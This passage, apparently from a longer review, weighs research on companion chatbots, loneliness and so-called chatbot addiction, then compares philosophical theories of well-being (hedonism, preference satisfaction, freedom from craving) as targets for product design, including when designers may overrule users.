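A single session is also a weak test of advice. Three weeks may be too short for a career decision to show benefits, and everyone in the trial talked to a chatbot, so the result can't show how much any conversation helped compared with none. It does show that following a chatbot's suggestions is poor evidence of having benefited from them. Still, people don't follow advice indiscriminately. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment in which they were less likely to adopt an AI's moral advice when it came with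 bad justifications.

### Companions and lonely people

Wanting without benefit is probably most common among people who use chatbots for company. In *The Rise of AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study as *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (2026).

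About 12% of these users said companionship was their main purpose. They reported lower wellbeing than other users with the same intensity of use, and the difference was about as large as the one between single people and everyone else in the survey. The gap between companionship users and other users was wider among people who used chatbots more intensely or confided in them more.

Across the survey as a whole, however, more intense use went with higher wellbeing. This may partly reflect how intensity was measured, which included how much people took pride in using chatbots and made them part of their routine, as well as how often they used them. Heavy use may also be a sign that something is missing from people's lives when they use chatbots for company, but harmless or pleasant when they use them for entertainment.

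The survey was taken at one time, so it can't show whether companion chatbots lower wellbeing or unhappy people seek them out. People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use chatbots mainly for company, which fits the second explanation. However, chatbot companionship did not seem to offset the lower wellbeing of people with few social ties. Diyi Yang, one of the researchers, told Stanford University (2026) that "in many cases, people actually feel more lonely engaging with AI", which is a stronger claim than the survey can support.

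The same problem affects much of the other evidence against AI companions. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) describes a longitudinal experiment in which heavier chatbot use was associated with more loneliness and emotional dependence and less social contact, but lonely people may use chatbots more. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) likewise links sustained companionship to lower wellbeing through reduced contact with people. Zhao and colleagues found this kind of displacement by experiment, though among people who mostly used AI for practical tasks.

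Experiments that give people an AI companion have more encouraging results. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews work by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger, and more than watching YouTube, writing a journal or talking to a task-based assistant. Even *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025), which is mainly about risks, accepts this benefit and attributes it to people's sense of being heard. The 2026 review also describes a six-week study in which students with a wellness-oriented companion improved in emotional and general wellbeing compared with students without one.

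In another study in that review, people exchanged daily texts with either an AI companion or a randomly assigned human peer. The human peer reduced loneliness more, even though a stranger is a fairly low standard for company. The comparison somewhat favored the humans, because the human pairs had met briefly in person and the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations.

These findings don't necessarily conflict with those of Zhao and colleagues. A chat can reduce a person's loneliness that evening even if months of such chats leave them with fewer people to call. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) similarly distinguishes between relieving momentary loneliness, which is especially useful to isolated people, and displacing human contact through heavy, dependent use.

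As with feeds, the benefit of a companion chatbot depends on what the person would have done otherwise. It is probably better than an evening alone with YouTube, but it may be a loss for someone who would have phoned a sister, even if the chat was pleasant. Users would give the chat much the same rating at the end in both cases.

### Is it an addiction?

Some users are sure they are addicted. In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026), Shen, Huang and colleagues distinguish escapist role-play, attachment to a companion and "epistemic rabbit holes", in which users keep wanting the next answer. According to CP24 (2026), they drew on hundreds of Reddit posts by people who called themselves addicted or feared they were. Such posts can show what compulsive use is like, but not how common it is. The posts also depend on self-diagnosis, and research on Instagram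 suggests that people call themselves addicted too readily.

Clinicians have not settled whether problematic chatbot use is an addiction. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of research on problematic AI use, notes that there is no official diagnosis of addiction to social chatbots. Vasiliu (2026), in *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, also does not treat it as an established disorder. Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, argue that the behavioural addiction framework does fit, and that intensive use may in rare cases contribute to psychotic symptoms in vulnerable people. Their paper is a viewpoint article based on emerging clinical observations, so it supports investigating such cases but does not estimate how often they occur.

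Existing studies can hardly settle whether repeated chatbot use raises wanting without raising wellbeing. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* covers 36 studies of dependence, 19 of them correlational. Many use questionnaires that were adapted from research on other technologies and have not yet been properly validated. In one survey, more than 76% of regular users had mild to moderate "problematic use". A figure this high may mean that the questions pick up ordinary enthusiasm, as addiction questions did when researchers used them to ask about time spent with friends.

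Kirk and colleagues think displacement describes their results better than addiction does. In addictions, a larger dose generally strengthens dependence, but their participants resisted the friendliest chatbot. The study also didn't find people pursuing the chatbot despite serious harm to their health, although a month-long trial of the general population on a fixed schedule would probably miss the rare people who do.

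A product can do badly on a welfare target without making anyone ill. Suppose a million people each spend ten minutes an evening wishing they were back in a conversation with a chatbot. Those minutes would add up to a large loss on the craving target, even if none of the people met any criterion for addiction.

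## Why might pleasure or fulfilled preferences be the right target?

A hedonist would count those evenings of wishing as a loss only if the wishing was unpleasant, while a desire theorist would count them as a loss because the wish went unfulfilled, no matter how little the person felt it. Both views are much older than Gloor's, and philosophers have had a long time to look for counterexamples.

### The argument from experience

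Jeremy Bentham called pleasure and pain the "sovereign masters" that point out what people ought to do and determine what they will do (quoted in Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, *Back to Bentham?*, 1997). The psychological claim now looks doubtful, since rats will keep returning to an electrified rod when a laser makes them want it. But the ethical claim could still be true, because pleasure might be the only thing that benefits people even if they often pursue something else.

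Bramble (2016), in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, bases the ethical claim on an "experience requirement", which is that an event can benefit or harm someone only if it changes what their experience is like. The argument for the requirement has two premises:

1. If something could benefit or harm a person without affecting their experience, it could also do so after they were dead.
2. Nothing can benefit or harm a person after they are dead.

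Bramble supports the second premise with the examples of Vincent van Gogh and Emily Dickinson, who dearly wanted people to appreciate their work and became very famous after they died. Their lives still seem unfortunate. Bramble admits that posthumous benefits might exist but be slight, but sees no principled reason why they would be slight.

Some desire theorists accept that events can harm the dead. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, imagines a parent who tries to give three children a good start, then goes into exile and never hears of them again. Because of the parent's mistakes, one child is unemployable, another has a breakdown and another becomes a thief. Parfit considers a "Success Theory", which counts all of a person's desires about their own life. On this theory the parent's life has gone worse, because the parent badly wanted to succeed at raising the children.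 Parfit adds that it should make no difference if the parent has died, since death only ensures that the parent never finds out. Parfit and Bramble therefore agree that unfelt harms are possible if and only if posthumous harms are.

Even if Bramble is right, the argument is a reason to choose the hedonic target over the preference target, but not over the craving target. Bramble gets from the experience requirement to hedonism by assuming that the changes in experience that matter are changes in pleasure and pain. Gloor's view also satisfies the requirement, because a craving counts only if the person feels it.

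An old objection to hedonism is that it makes a contented pig's life as good as a philosopher's. John Stuart Mill thought it better to be "Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied", and some hedonists have tried to explain this by ranking certain pleasures as higher. Nozick, in *The Experience Machine* (1974, expanded in 1989), replies that nobody has adequately defined the higher pleasures. Even with a definition, it would be unclear how much lower pleasure could outweigh a higher one, and a designer would need to know this before adding pleasures up. In replying to the standard objections, Bramble emphasizes variety among a person's pleasures, which would also make the hedonic score more complicated than a simple sum.

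### Would you plug in?

Nozick asks readers to imagine a machine that could give them any experience they liked. They would float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains, believing they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Other people could plug in too, so nobody would have to stay outside to look after others. If only experience matters, plugging in for life seems an excellent choice. Nozick expects most readers to refuse, partly because they want to do things, not just feel as if they were.

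The 1989 text also gives an example without a machine. Someone takes pride in their art, marriage and children, but never finds out that critics snicker at the art, their partner has secret affairs and their children detest them. Few parents would want this life for a child, however happy it felt.

Nozick thinks contact with reality is good for people whether or not they want it, and that they want it because it is good, so he is not defending fulfilled preferences as the right target here.

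Many philosophers have treated the experience machine as a decisive refutation of hedonism, but people might refuse to plug in because of status quo bias, an unreasonable preference for keeping things as they are. To test this, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked people to imagine they were already in a machine and say whether they wanted to leave. The Chronicle of Higher Education reports that the answers depended on what he told them about their real lives, and many chose to stay even when they would have a life of luxury outside.

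In De Brigard's version, however, the machine is the status quo, so status quo bias favours staying in. Weijers (2013) tried to remove this bias in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* by asking about a stranger, Boris, who has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Nearly all of Boris's best experiences happened in the machine. Rowland (2017) changed the story in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* so that Boris would be equally happy either way.

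| Scenario | Share choosing reality |
|---|---|
| Nozick's original machine | 84% |
| Already in a machine, no information about real life | 54% |
| Already in a machine, real life is in a maximum-security prison | 13% |
| Already in a machine, real life is as a multimillionaire artist | 50% |
| Boris, with the machine far more enjoyable | about 45% |
| Boris, with both lives equally enjoyable | 90% |

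These surveys are small, with only 24 people answering the question about prison and about 80 answering each question about Boris. But we would expect this pattern if people care about both pleasure and reality and trade one against the other. Rowland thinks many people believe that pleasure matters most but is not the only thing that matters.

The last row is the most direct evidence against hedonism, since a hedonist should regard Boris's two lives as equally good. But it doesn't show that reality is worth much, because when two options are tied on pleasure, even a faint distrust of machines could decide between them. Most of Rowland's participants, however, wrote that reality matters in itself. Stevenson (2018), in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, doubts that any of these scenarios reveals what people think is good for someone,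 and suggests that people are working out which option would have better results.

De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still thinks biases of this kind explain why people are reluctant to plug in, and adds that people already find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life. That is a fair point about temporary visits, but Nozick never opposed those, and his thought experiment is about spending a whole life in a virtual world.

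### What people choose and how it feels

Economists usually infer what is good for people from their choices. Kahneman and colleagues distinguish an outcome's "decision utility", which is the weight it has in someone's choices, from its "experienced utility", which is how pleasant or unpleasant it feels. In their example, a patient with severe amnesia has two toasters, one of which gives an electric shock. The patient never remembers the shock and so uses either toaster, which means the two have the same decision utility but very different experienced utilities.

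People with normal memories make similar mistakes. In one experiment, 32 people held a hand in painfully cold water twice. One trial lasted 60 seconds at 14°C. The other began the same way but continued for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which still hurt. Each person then chose which trial to repeat, and 69% chose the longer one, even though it included all the pain of the shorter one and more.

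Kahneman and colleagues explain this by how people remember an episode. Its remembered quality depends mostly on its most intense moment and its end:

*Remembered pain ≈ (worst pain + final pain) / 2*

For most participants, pain fell during the extra half minute, on average from 8.5 to 4.4 on a scale that went up to 14. If the pain was at its worst after a minute, the formula gives 8.5 for the short trial and about 6.5 for the long one. Among patients having a colonoscopy, the length of the procedure had almost no correlation (0.03) with how bad they later said it was. In another study of 682 patients, doctors left the instrument in place for about an extra minute in half of them. This was mildly uncomfortable, but those patients remembered the whole procedure as less unpleasant.

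These results count against treating choices or ratings as measures of pleasure, but they are less of a problem for treating fulfilled preferences as the target. When people compared descriptions of a long and a short trial, almost all chose the short one. They had never preferred more pain, so a desire theorist can say that the original choice rested on a misleading memory and did not express what they wanted.

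People also make mistakes when they forecast how they will feel. In *Experienced utility as a standard of policy evaluation*, Kahneman and Sugden (2005) point out that people underestimate how far they will adapt to new circumstances and exaggerate the importance of whatever they are thinking about. They propose basing economic appraisal on measurements of experience instead.

Kahneman and colleagues, like Bentham, evaluate a whole episode by adding up the value of its moments. They derive this method from a few assumptions, such as that a neutral moment changes nothing and that improving any part improves the whole. The order of the moments therefore doesn't matter, but Nozick objects that most people would rather have a life that gets happier than one that gets sadder, even if the total happiness is the same. *Back to Kahneman* argues that researchers may also struggle to find episodes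 whose moments they can measure completely and whose value doesn't depend on what else happens to the person.

Kahneman and colleagues offer a way to measure pleasure when someone has already decided that feelings are the right standard, but they don't claim that pleasure is all that matters.

Adding up moments of pleasure also leads to a puzzle from the philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart. Kraut (2024) describes "McTaggart's oyster", a creature that feels no pain and only the mildest pleasure but lives for an extremely long time. Suppose a wonderful human life lasts 90 years and contains 100 units of pleasure a year, while the oyster gets one unit a year. After 9,000 years, the oyster's total pleasure exceeds the human's.

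McTaggart accepted this conclusion, and Heathwood, in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, gives an argument for a similar one. Fifty excellent years seem worse than a hundred years each 95% as good, and those seem worse than two hundred years each slightly worse still. After 45 such steps, each year is only about a tenth as good as at the start, but the life lasts over a quadrillion years. If every step is an improvement, the last life must be better than the first. Anyone who rejects that has to say which step isn't an improvement, or deny that "better than" carries over from one step to the next.

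### Authority over one's own good

The main argument for targeting fulfilled preferences is that a person's good has to be something they could care about. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, quotes Peter Railton, who thought that denying this would give us "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". If a life of quiet scholarship has no appeal for someone and never would, it is hard to see how it could be good for them, however highly others rate it.

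Parfit retells a story about Sigmund Freud that shows how the preference target differs from the hedonic one. Near the end of his life, Freud refused painkillers because he would rather think in torment than be confusedly euphoric. The painkillers would have made him feel better but frustrated one of his strongest preferences. The preference target also explains why someone might refuse the experience machine, since a person who wants to write a novel does not get what they want by only having the experience of writing one.

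Hedonists can try to account for Freud's case by redefining pleasure. Parfit describes a view called Preference-Hedonism, on which the better of two experiences is the one the person prefers, knowing what both are like. Freud's clear-headed torment then counts as the better experience. But on this view only what a person can notice in their own mind matters, so someone who wants not to be deceived loses nothing if the deception is perfect.

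Many economists define preference by choice, so people are by definition better off when they get what they choose. This makes welfare easy to measure, but Heathwood replies that this is no evidence that the theory is true. Most philosophers who defend preferences as the target therefore count only some of what people choose toward welfare.

### Which preferences should count?

A common proposal is to count what a person would want if they knew all the relevant facts. In the nineteenth century, Henry Sidgwick considered defining a person's good as what they would now want if they could accurately foresee and vividly imagine the consequences of every option. This excludes desires based on ordinary mistakes, such as wanting to eat something without knowing it is poisonous.

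But a fully informed person could still want something strange. Parfit borrows a character from John Rawls who wants to spend his life counting blades of grass. Suppose the man knows that he could make great advances in applied mathematics and still prefers to count. If informed preference is all that matters, counting grass is best for him. Sidgwick rejected this definition of a person's good and added that the desires must be in harmony with reason. That addition brings back the independent standard that desire theorists had hoped to avoid.

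Another proposal uses second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. Harry Frankfurt made the idea famous with the example of an unwilling addict, who wants a drug but wants not to be moved by that desire. Frankfurt was explaining freedom of the will, but others have applied the idea to well-being by discounting desires that a person would rather not have. Parfit objects that this gives the wrong answer about pain. Someone in agony strongly wants the agony to stop and would much rather not have that desire, since without it they would not be in pain. Discounting the desire would imply that the pain isn't bad for them, which is absurd.

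Heathwood proposes separating two senses of "want". People want something in the behavioural sense if they are disposed to try to get it. They want it in the sense of genuine attraction if it appeals to them and they look forward to it with some enthusiasm. Heathwood borrows an example from Justin Gosling, who longs for a walk in the country but goes with a sinking heart to comfort a depressed acquaintance. Gosling wants to make the visit in the behavioural sense, because he chooses it, but he isn't genuinely attracted to it.

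According to Heathwood, only genuine attraction affects well-being. This explains how people can sacrifice their own good. If you let a friend have the last slice of pizza when you would love to eat it yourself, you do what you most want in the behavioural sense, but you lose out because the slice was what appealed to you. It also explains why Warren Quinn's imaginary man, who turns on every radio he sees but has no interest in hearing anything, gains nothing by doing it.

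This distinction often favours cravings over calm, considered wishes. Heathwood describes a smoker who craves cigarettes for a month and resists because smoking causes cancer. Cigarettes appeal to him strongly, while not smoking has no appeal in itself. The month therefore goes badly for him, even though quitting may be worth it for his later years. By the same reasoning, the tenant's eager wish for another reply may count that evening, while a cool decision to be in bed by half past ten may not. Kleinberg and colleagues' model of feeds, by contrast, counts only the reflective self's preferences.

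These proposals all exclude some desires, which doesn't help when a person has too few. Tully (2017), in *Depression and the Problem of Absent Desires*, cites Viktor Frankl's account of concentration camp prisoners who lay on their bunks, ignored threats and no longer seemed to want anything. Someone with no desires has no frustrated ones, so a simple desire theory gives no reason to say that they are badly off or that rescue would benefit them. Tully argues that more sophisticated theories, including ones that appeal to past or idealized desires, either fail to solve the problem or create new ones.

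### Parfit's drug

In Parfit's best-known case against adding up desires, he offers to inject you with an addictive drug. From then on, you will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful, but it becomes very painful if unfulfilled for an hour. You will always have plenty of the drug. The injection and its after-effects are also neither pleasant nor painful, and you will spend the rest of each day as you do now.

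Most people would decline, and would regret the addiction if Parfit injected them anyway. But their regret would probably be weaker than the desire they had each morning. Suppose the morning desire has strength 10 and the wish to be free of the addiction has strength 3, and count both every day for a year:

*Preference score = 365 × 10 − 365 × 3 = 2,555*

Adding up fulfilled preferences makes the addiction a large benefit, while the hedonic score is zero because nothing about the drug feels good or bad. Parfit finds the first result implausible, and people who aren't hedonists can agree.

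Parfit's solution is to count only global preferences, which are about a whole life or about some part of it considered as a whole. Both before and after the injection, you would prefer a life without the addiction. Parfit doesn't count the desires you have each morning separately, because you took them into account when you formed that preference. On this version, the drug makes your life worse.

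Heathwood isn't convinced by Parfit's appeal to global preferences, partly because it is unclear which preferences are global. Parfit surely wants to include the hope of becoming a philosopher, but that hope isn't about a whole life. If preferences about part of a life considered as a whole also count, then so could a preference for this morning's drug injection, because someone could consider that as a whole too.

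Heathwood also doubts that the case is coherent. If you strongly want the injection while knowingly receiving it, you would seem to be enjoying it. Parfit's own account of pleasure, as experience that a person wants while having it, supports this. The drug would then resemble a daily coffee that you love and can always get, and introducing someone to a harmless pleasure benefits them. If the drug has no appeal and you just find yourself taking it, you want it only in the behavioural sense, and Heathwood agrees that you gain nothing.

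Experiments on wanting and liking show that a strong pull can exist without signs of pleasure, which makes the second possibility more realistic than it sounds. On that reading, Parfit and Heathwood agree that the daily injections are worthless. They still disagree about a drug that the person enjoys but wishes they had never started. Heathwood compares this to the case of someone whose severe religious upbringing left them averse to innocent pleasures. It would be best to lose the aversion, but if they can't, they are better off with the pleasures. This argument is persuasive when the aversion is a prejudice, but less so when the person has thought carefully about what the habit displaces.

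A related problem arises when an offer would change what a person wants. Heathwood imagines a billionaire who offers you a new city, new friends and a new career, none of which appeals to you, along with a pill that will gradually make you want them all. More of your desires would be fulfilled in the new life than in your present one. Heathwood accepts that the new life would be better for you, although he would turn it down. If we judged the offer by your present desires, we would also have to say that an unfamiliar dish you don't want to try can't be better for you, even if you would love it.

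### When may a designer overrule the user?

Paternalism means interfering with someone's choices for their own good. Mill, though a hedonist, argued against it in *On Liberty*, partly because ordinary people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. The tenant knows about tomorrow's work, the quarrel with the flatmate and how the evening feels, while a designer sees only a log. A designer who overrules the tenant must also rely on a theory of well-being that the tenant may reject. People disagree about such theories even in simple cases, as they did about whether Boris should choose a delightful illusion or a duller reality.

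Desire theorists hold that something is good for users partly because they care about it. Their preferences are therefore more than evidence of what is good for them, which better evidence might contradict. A designer who gives them something else because it is supposedly better may not benefit them at all.

The best reply is that a choice or a rating often doesn't express what the user cares about. People in the cold-water experiment chose more pain without wanting it. The colonoscopy patients rated the procedure better when it included an extra minute of discomfort. Parfit's addict takes the drug every morning but wishes never to have started. In the phone experiment by Allcott and colleagues, most people who could set themselves time limits did so. If a designer gives less weight to a user's late-night clicks because the user has asked for help stopping, the designer is following one of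 the user's preferences over another.

This reply depends on good evidence of what the user wants on reflection. People can absorb a strict attitude to pleasure from their upbringing, and some seem to call themselves addicted to Instagram because they learned the phrase from the news. A designer therefore shouldn't assume that the stricter preference is more authentic. Letting people compare the alternatives directly helps, since that was enough to correct the mistake about cold water.

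How the designer acts on the doubt also matters. Leaving a thumbs up out of the training data affects what the product will offer later, but doesn't stop the user from doing anything. Locking an app at half past ten is more restrictive, and is much easier to justify if the user set the limit. Giving advice falls between the two. Tully notes that some people with depression expect little enjoyment from an activity but still enjoy it when they do it, so their choices understate how much they would like a walk with a friend. Telling them so may correct their forecast, and they can still say no.

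Hedonists could support overriding a person's informed choice whenever the result would feel better. They don't have to, because a theory of what is good for people doesn't settle what others may do to them. But if pleasure is all that benefits a person, the only objections left to overriding the choice are about rights, side effects or the risk of error. Freud refused painkillers to keep his mind clear, knowing what they would do to his pain and his thinking. A doctor who secretly gave him the drugs could not claim to be correcting a mistake about how they would feel, and would have to believe that Freud's preference for a clear mind had no bearing on what was good for him.

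## Why might freedom from craving be the right target?

Someone who is completely at ease may have nothing to gain from more pleasure. Philosophers in ancient Greece and India defended versions of this idea, and some philosophers still do. Hedonists reject it because they think extra pleasure would benefit even a perfectly contented person. Simple desire theorists also reject it, because they think such a person would benefit from forming a new desire and having it fulfilled.

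Philosophers sometimes call theories built on this idea "minimalist". On these theories, well-being is the absence of something bad, such as pain, craving or frustrated preferences, and nothing can raise it further once the bad thing is gone. Some objective list theories are also minimalist, holding that a lack of autonomy harms people but full autonomy only brings them to an untroubled level.

One attraction of these views is that pleasure never has to make up for agony. Suppose ten hours of torture count for −10,000 on the hedonic score and an hour of mild pleasure counts for 1. A life with the torture and 10,001 hours of mild pleasure then scores 1. Many people find it hard to believe that this life is better than a calm one that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant, which scores 0.

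A hedonist could make the torture harder to justify by giving suffering extra weight. Mathison (2018), in *Asymmetries and Ill-Being*, argues that a pain is worse than an equally intense pleasure is good. On this view, outweighing the torture would take more pleasure, but it would still be possible. So believing that suffering matters more than happiness isn't enough to support freedom from craving as the target, since that target gives pleasure no weight of its own.

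### Having enough

In *Letter to Menoeceus*, Epicurus calls pleasure the aim of life, but he means freedom from bodily pain and mental trouble. He says drinking parties and expensive fish don't make a life pleasant. In his view, someone free from pain and fear doesn't need to look for anything else, and we feel the lack of pleasure only when its absence hurts.

Epicurus recommends wanting things that are easy to get. He divides desires into natural and groundless ones, and says that only some of the natural ones are necessary for life, bodily ease or happiness. He allows luxury, and thinks the people who need it least enjoy it most. The University of Notre Dame's *Epicurus’ Letter to Menoeceus* includes an extract in which the ancient biographer Diogenes Laertius quotes him as calling peace of mind a pleasure of rest and joy a pleasure of motion.

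Epicurus also claims that plain food gives as much pleasure as a costly meal once hunger has gone. This is psychologically doubtful, because people who are no longer hungry still enjoy dessert. Modern minimalists don't have to defend the claim, because they can grant that dessert adds pleasure but deny that it makes a contented person better off.

### How dark is the Buddhist view?

Buddhist texts use the word *duḥkha* for suffering, dissatisfaction and unease. Harris (2014), in *Suffering and the Shape of Well-Being in Buddhist Ethics*, explains the traditional division into three kinds:

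- Explicit suffering is ordinary pain, grief or frustration.
- The suffering of change affects pleasures. They end, and a person who craves them wants more even while they last.
- Conditioned suffering affects every experience of an unawakened person, because everything they have depends on causes they can't control.

Harris compares these points to what one might point out to a friend with an abusive partner. The abuse is awful, the good periods always end, and fear of what comes next spoils even those.

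The problem is craving and the ignorance that produces it, not pleasure. An awakened person who eats an apple still enjoys the taste but does not crave it. In one text, the Buddha claims to experience more pleasure in deep meditation than a king who has every luxury. In another, monks overhear Bhaddiya, a king who has become a monk, repeating "what bliss". He explains that as king he always feared losing his wealth, despite his guards, and that he is finally at ease.

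Scholars disagree about whether pleasure does any good to people who crave it. The Buddha compares them to a leper who gets some satisfaction from scratching and burning his sores. Harris takes this to mean that such pleasure is itself a kind of suffering, rather than a good outweighed by later pain. In *Is Buddhism without rebirth ‘nihilism with a happy face’?*, Baker instead takes it to mean that pleasure never fully satisfies a craving mind, and that chasing it brings no lasting happiness, but that it may still be good while it lasts.

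Baker imagines someone walking by a lake when the sun breaks through the clouds. The walker feels uplifted and grateful to be alive. Part of the walker's mind may want brighter colours, and the view will not last, so the experience contains some *duḥkha*. But this trace of dissatisfaction does not make the experience bad, just as one typo does not make a literary masterpiece a bad book.

In *Negative Utilitarianism and Buddhist Intuition*, Contestabile (2014) links Buddhism to negative utilitarianism, a family of views that prioritize reducing suffering, and finds that some forms of both include the belief that non-existence is a perfect state. Baker accepts that, by Buddhist standards, the total of human welfare so far may be negative. This does not mean that every unawakened life must be bad, and Buddhist texts describe rebirth as a god as a time of abundant happiness.

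If the walker consciously longs for brighter colours, even slightly, the craving score ranks the walk below dreamless sleep. Baker's reading does not support that ranking. Harris takes a harsher view of pleasure, but argues that the texts do not settle which theory of well-being is correct. A Buddhist could value a mind free of suffering, the fulfilment of well-informed desires, or a list of virtues. Buddhist thought therefore gives more support to reducing craving than to treating craving as the only thing that matters.

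### What counts as a craving

Gloor draws on both traditions but defines craving more exactly, as the felt need for one's present experience to be different. Some cravings start with the thought of a missing experience, as when a smoker longs for a cigarette. Others start with something unwelcome in the present, such as an uncomfortable shoe. In extreme suffering, a person may want the whole experience to stop, whatever the consequences.

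Craving is easy to confuse with other things that people call wanting, so the definition excludes a good deal:

| | What it is | Does the person have to feel it? | Can it be fulfilled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | What someone would choose if they had every option | No, it persists during sleep | Yes, sometimes without the person knowing |
| Reflective desire | A conscious wish based on one's goals, such as wanting to eat healthily | Yes, but it need not be an urge | Yes |
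| Craving | A need for the present experience to be different | Yes, always | No, it can only end |

Gloor argues that forgetting a craving can be as good as getting its object. As evidence, he points to how readily people accept substitutes, such as talking to friends instead of having a drink. This suggests that they were trying to escape the craving more than to get its object.

People with a rare condition called pain asymbolia report feeling pain without minding it. If nobody has any reason to relieve such pain, ordinary pain may be bad because of the need for it to stop. But a hedonist can accept the example by saying that pain one does not mind is not unpleasant.

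Gloor also suggests why ordinary contentment can seem second-rate. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger thinks that people often call a state neutral when they are slightly bored, worried or uncomfortable and have stopped noticing it. If so, people who compare pleasure with a "neutral" state are usually comparing it with mild suffering, which would help explain why pleasure seems better.

### A warm bed at three in the morning

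In the main example, it is three in the morning and you are half-asleep in a comfortable bed. You are not thirsty and have no reason to get up soon. You learn that you could have the most intense pleasure you have ever experienced if you walked through the cold for a minute. After two hours you would go back to sleep and wake with no memory of it.

You might go because you have a goal of experiencing great pleasure, or because imagining it has made you crave it. But Gloor thinks it would be perfectly fine to stay where you are. A hedonist would consider staying a huge mistake, because if the pleasure is worth 100 units a minute for two hours, you would be giving up 12,000 units to avoid a minute of cold. On the craving score you do better in bed, since the pleasure doesn't improve your score and the cold may bother you.

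Many people would probably stay, but a hedonist can attribute that to sleepiness. Suppose instead that two hours of agony will start soon unless you take the same cold walk, and that you would forget the agony too. Staying would be a terrible choice, even though you might be just as comfortable now. So your contentment at three o'clock can't be what makes it fine to turn down the pleasure.

A tranquilist has to say that the agony would be full of craving, whereas nobody would miss the pleasure. This answer is consistent, but neither it nor the example will persuade someone who thinks two hours of ecstasy would be good for you whether or not you missed them. The example does show that a person can turn down great pleasure without being confused about what they want.

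### Frustration that nobody feels

Fehige (1998), in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, defends a minimalist view about preferences. Antifrustrationism is the claim that, other things being equal, having a satisfied preference is exactly as good as not having that preference. Peter Singer once put a similar thought in terms of bookkeeping, in which creating a preference enters a debit and satisfying it only cancels the debit. As a score:

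*Antifrustrationist score = −(sum of the strengths of frustrated preferences)*

The forty replies the tenant gets by chatting until eleven add nothing to the antifrustrationist score. The frustrated wish for sleep, with strength 30, gives the evening a score of −30, compared with 0 for stopping after the letter. If the wish for sleep has strength 10, chatting has the higher ordinary preference score, but stopping still has the higher antifrustrationist score, 0 compared with −10.

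This can look like the craving target with different words. But a preference does not have to be felt or even conscious. For Fehige, what matters is the attitude a person would have to something if they represented it fully in their mind. The two views therefore disagree in both directions:

| | Antifrustrationist score | Craving score |
|---|---|---|
| The tenant sleeps, unaware that the landlord has spent the deposit | Loss | No loss |
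| The tenant waits impatiently for a reply, then gets it | No loss | Loss |
| The tenant has a headache and badly wants it to stop | Loss | Loss |
| An app makes the tenant want a badge and awards it at once | No gain | No gain |

(The second row assumes that the tenant wanted only the reply, and not an immediate one.)

Antifrustrationists can agree with Parfit that a parent in exile is worse off if the children's lives go badly, even if the parent never hears about it. They can also explain why Parfit's addictive drug is bad for the person who takes it. On their view, satisfying the desire for the drug each morning does the person no good, and the wish to be free of it goes unmet.

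Contestabile reports that Fehige believes the Buddha would support his antifrustrationism, but this is only partly convincing. Harris notes that the Buddha can be motivated to go out for alms each day without craving the result. If he returned with an empty bowl, he would have a frustrated preference but no craving. An antifrustrationist would count that as a loss, but the Buddhist diagnosis of suffering would not seem to apply.

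It is also unclear whether frustration is what makes people badly off. Mathison argues that desire theorists should explain harm by aversions, the negative counterpart of desires, instead of by frustrated desires. Suppose someone loses a lottery they wanted to win, and also has a toothache they want just as strongly to be rid of. The two count as equally bad on the antifrustrationist score. On an account based on aversion, the toothache harms the person, while losing the lottery presumably just leaves them without a benefit. That seems closer to how most people would describe this, but it relies on the idea of a benefit, which minimalists reject.

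### Is craving the same as incentive salience?

Gloor writes that cravings operate through a primitive, short-sighted system of motivation, which sounds a lot like incentive salience, the pull that Berridge and Robinson study. Craving and incentive salience overlap, but each can occur without the other. The thirsty volunteers who drank more after a glimpse of a happy face reported no change in mood, and nothing suggests that they felt a need for their experience to be different. Someone with a bad headache does feel that need, although no reward is attracting them. A smoker whose plane is about to land probably has both the pull and the craving.

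Cravings have to be felt, so a target of freedom from craving treats unconscious wanting as harmless in itself, although it may lead to cravings later. Widening the target to include unconscious wanting would mean giving a lower rating to moments that the person experiences as flawless. Tranquilism gives no reason to do that, since its central idea is that an experience is bad when the person having it needs it to change.

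People who worry about unconscious wanting usually worry that it makes users act against their own wishes. The preference target can account for this concern more directly, because it counts a frustrated wish even when the person feels no urge.

The research on wanting counts against one of Gloor's psychological claims. Gloor holds that when reflection does not move us, cravings do, and that all cravings are suffering. If so, pleasure attracts us only by first making us uncomfortable. But the volunteers seem to have pursued a reward without either a reflective reason or a felt need. Gloor disclaims commitment to any specific neuroscientific theory, and cravings could be bad for people even if they explain less of what people do than Gloor claims. Still, anyone drawn to the view because suffering seemed to drive every impulse has less reason to accept it.

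### Pizza, potatoes and the best moments of a life

Gloor accepts that eating pizza may give more pleasure than eating potatoes, as most people would say, but thinks the difference can be irrelevant. People who compare the two meals do so from outside the experience of eating them. Someone absorbed in a plate of potatoes, who isn't thinking of pizza and doesn't need the taste to be any richer, finds nothing wrong with the meal. In that case, the extra pleasure pizza would give is no more relevant than a difference in how many endorphins the two meals release.

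The comparison with endorphins is the weak part of this reply. Nobody feels their endorphin level directly, but a person eating good pizza can taste how good it is without thinking about potatoes. A hedonist can agree that the potato eater has no complaint and still think the pizza eater is having a better time. The disagreement is about whether having no complaint is the highest standard an experience can meet.

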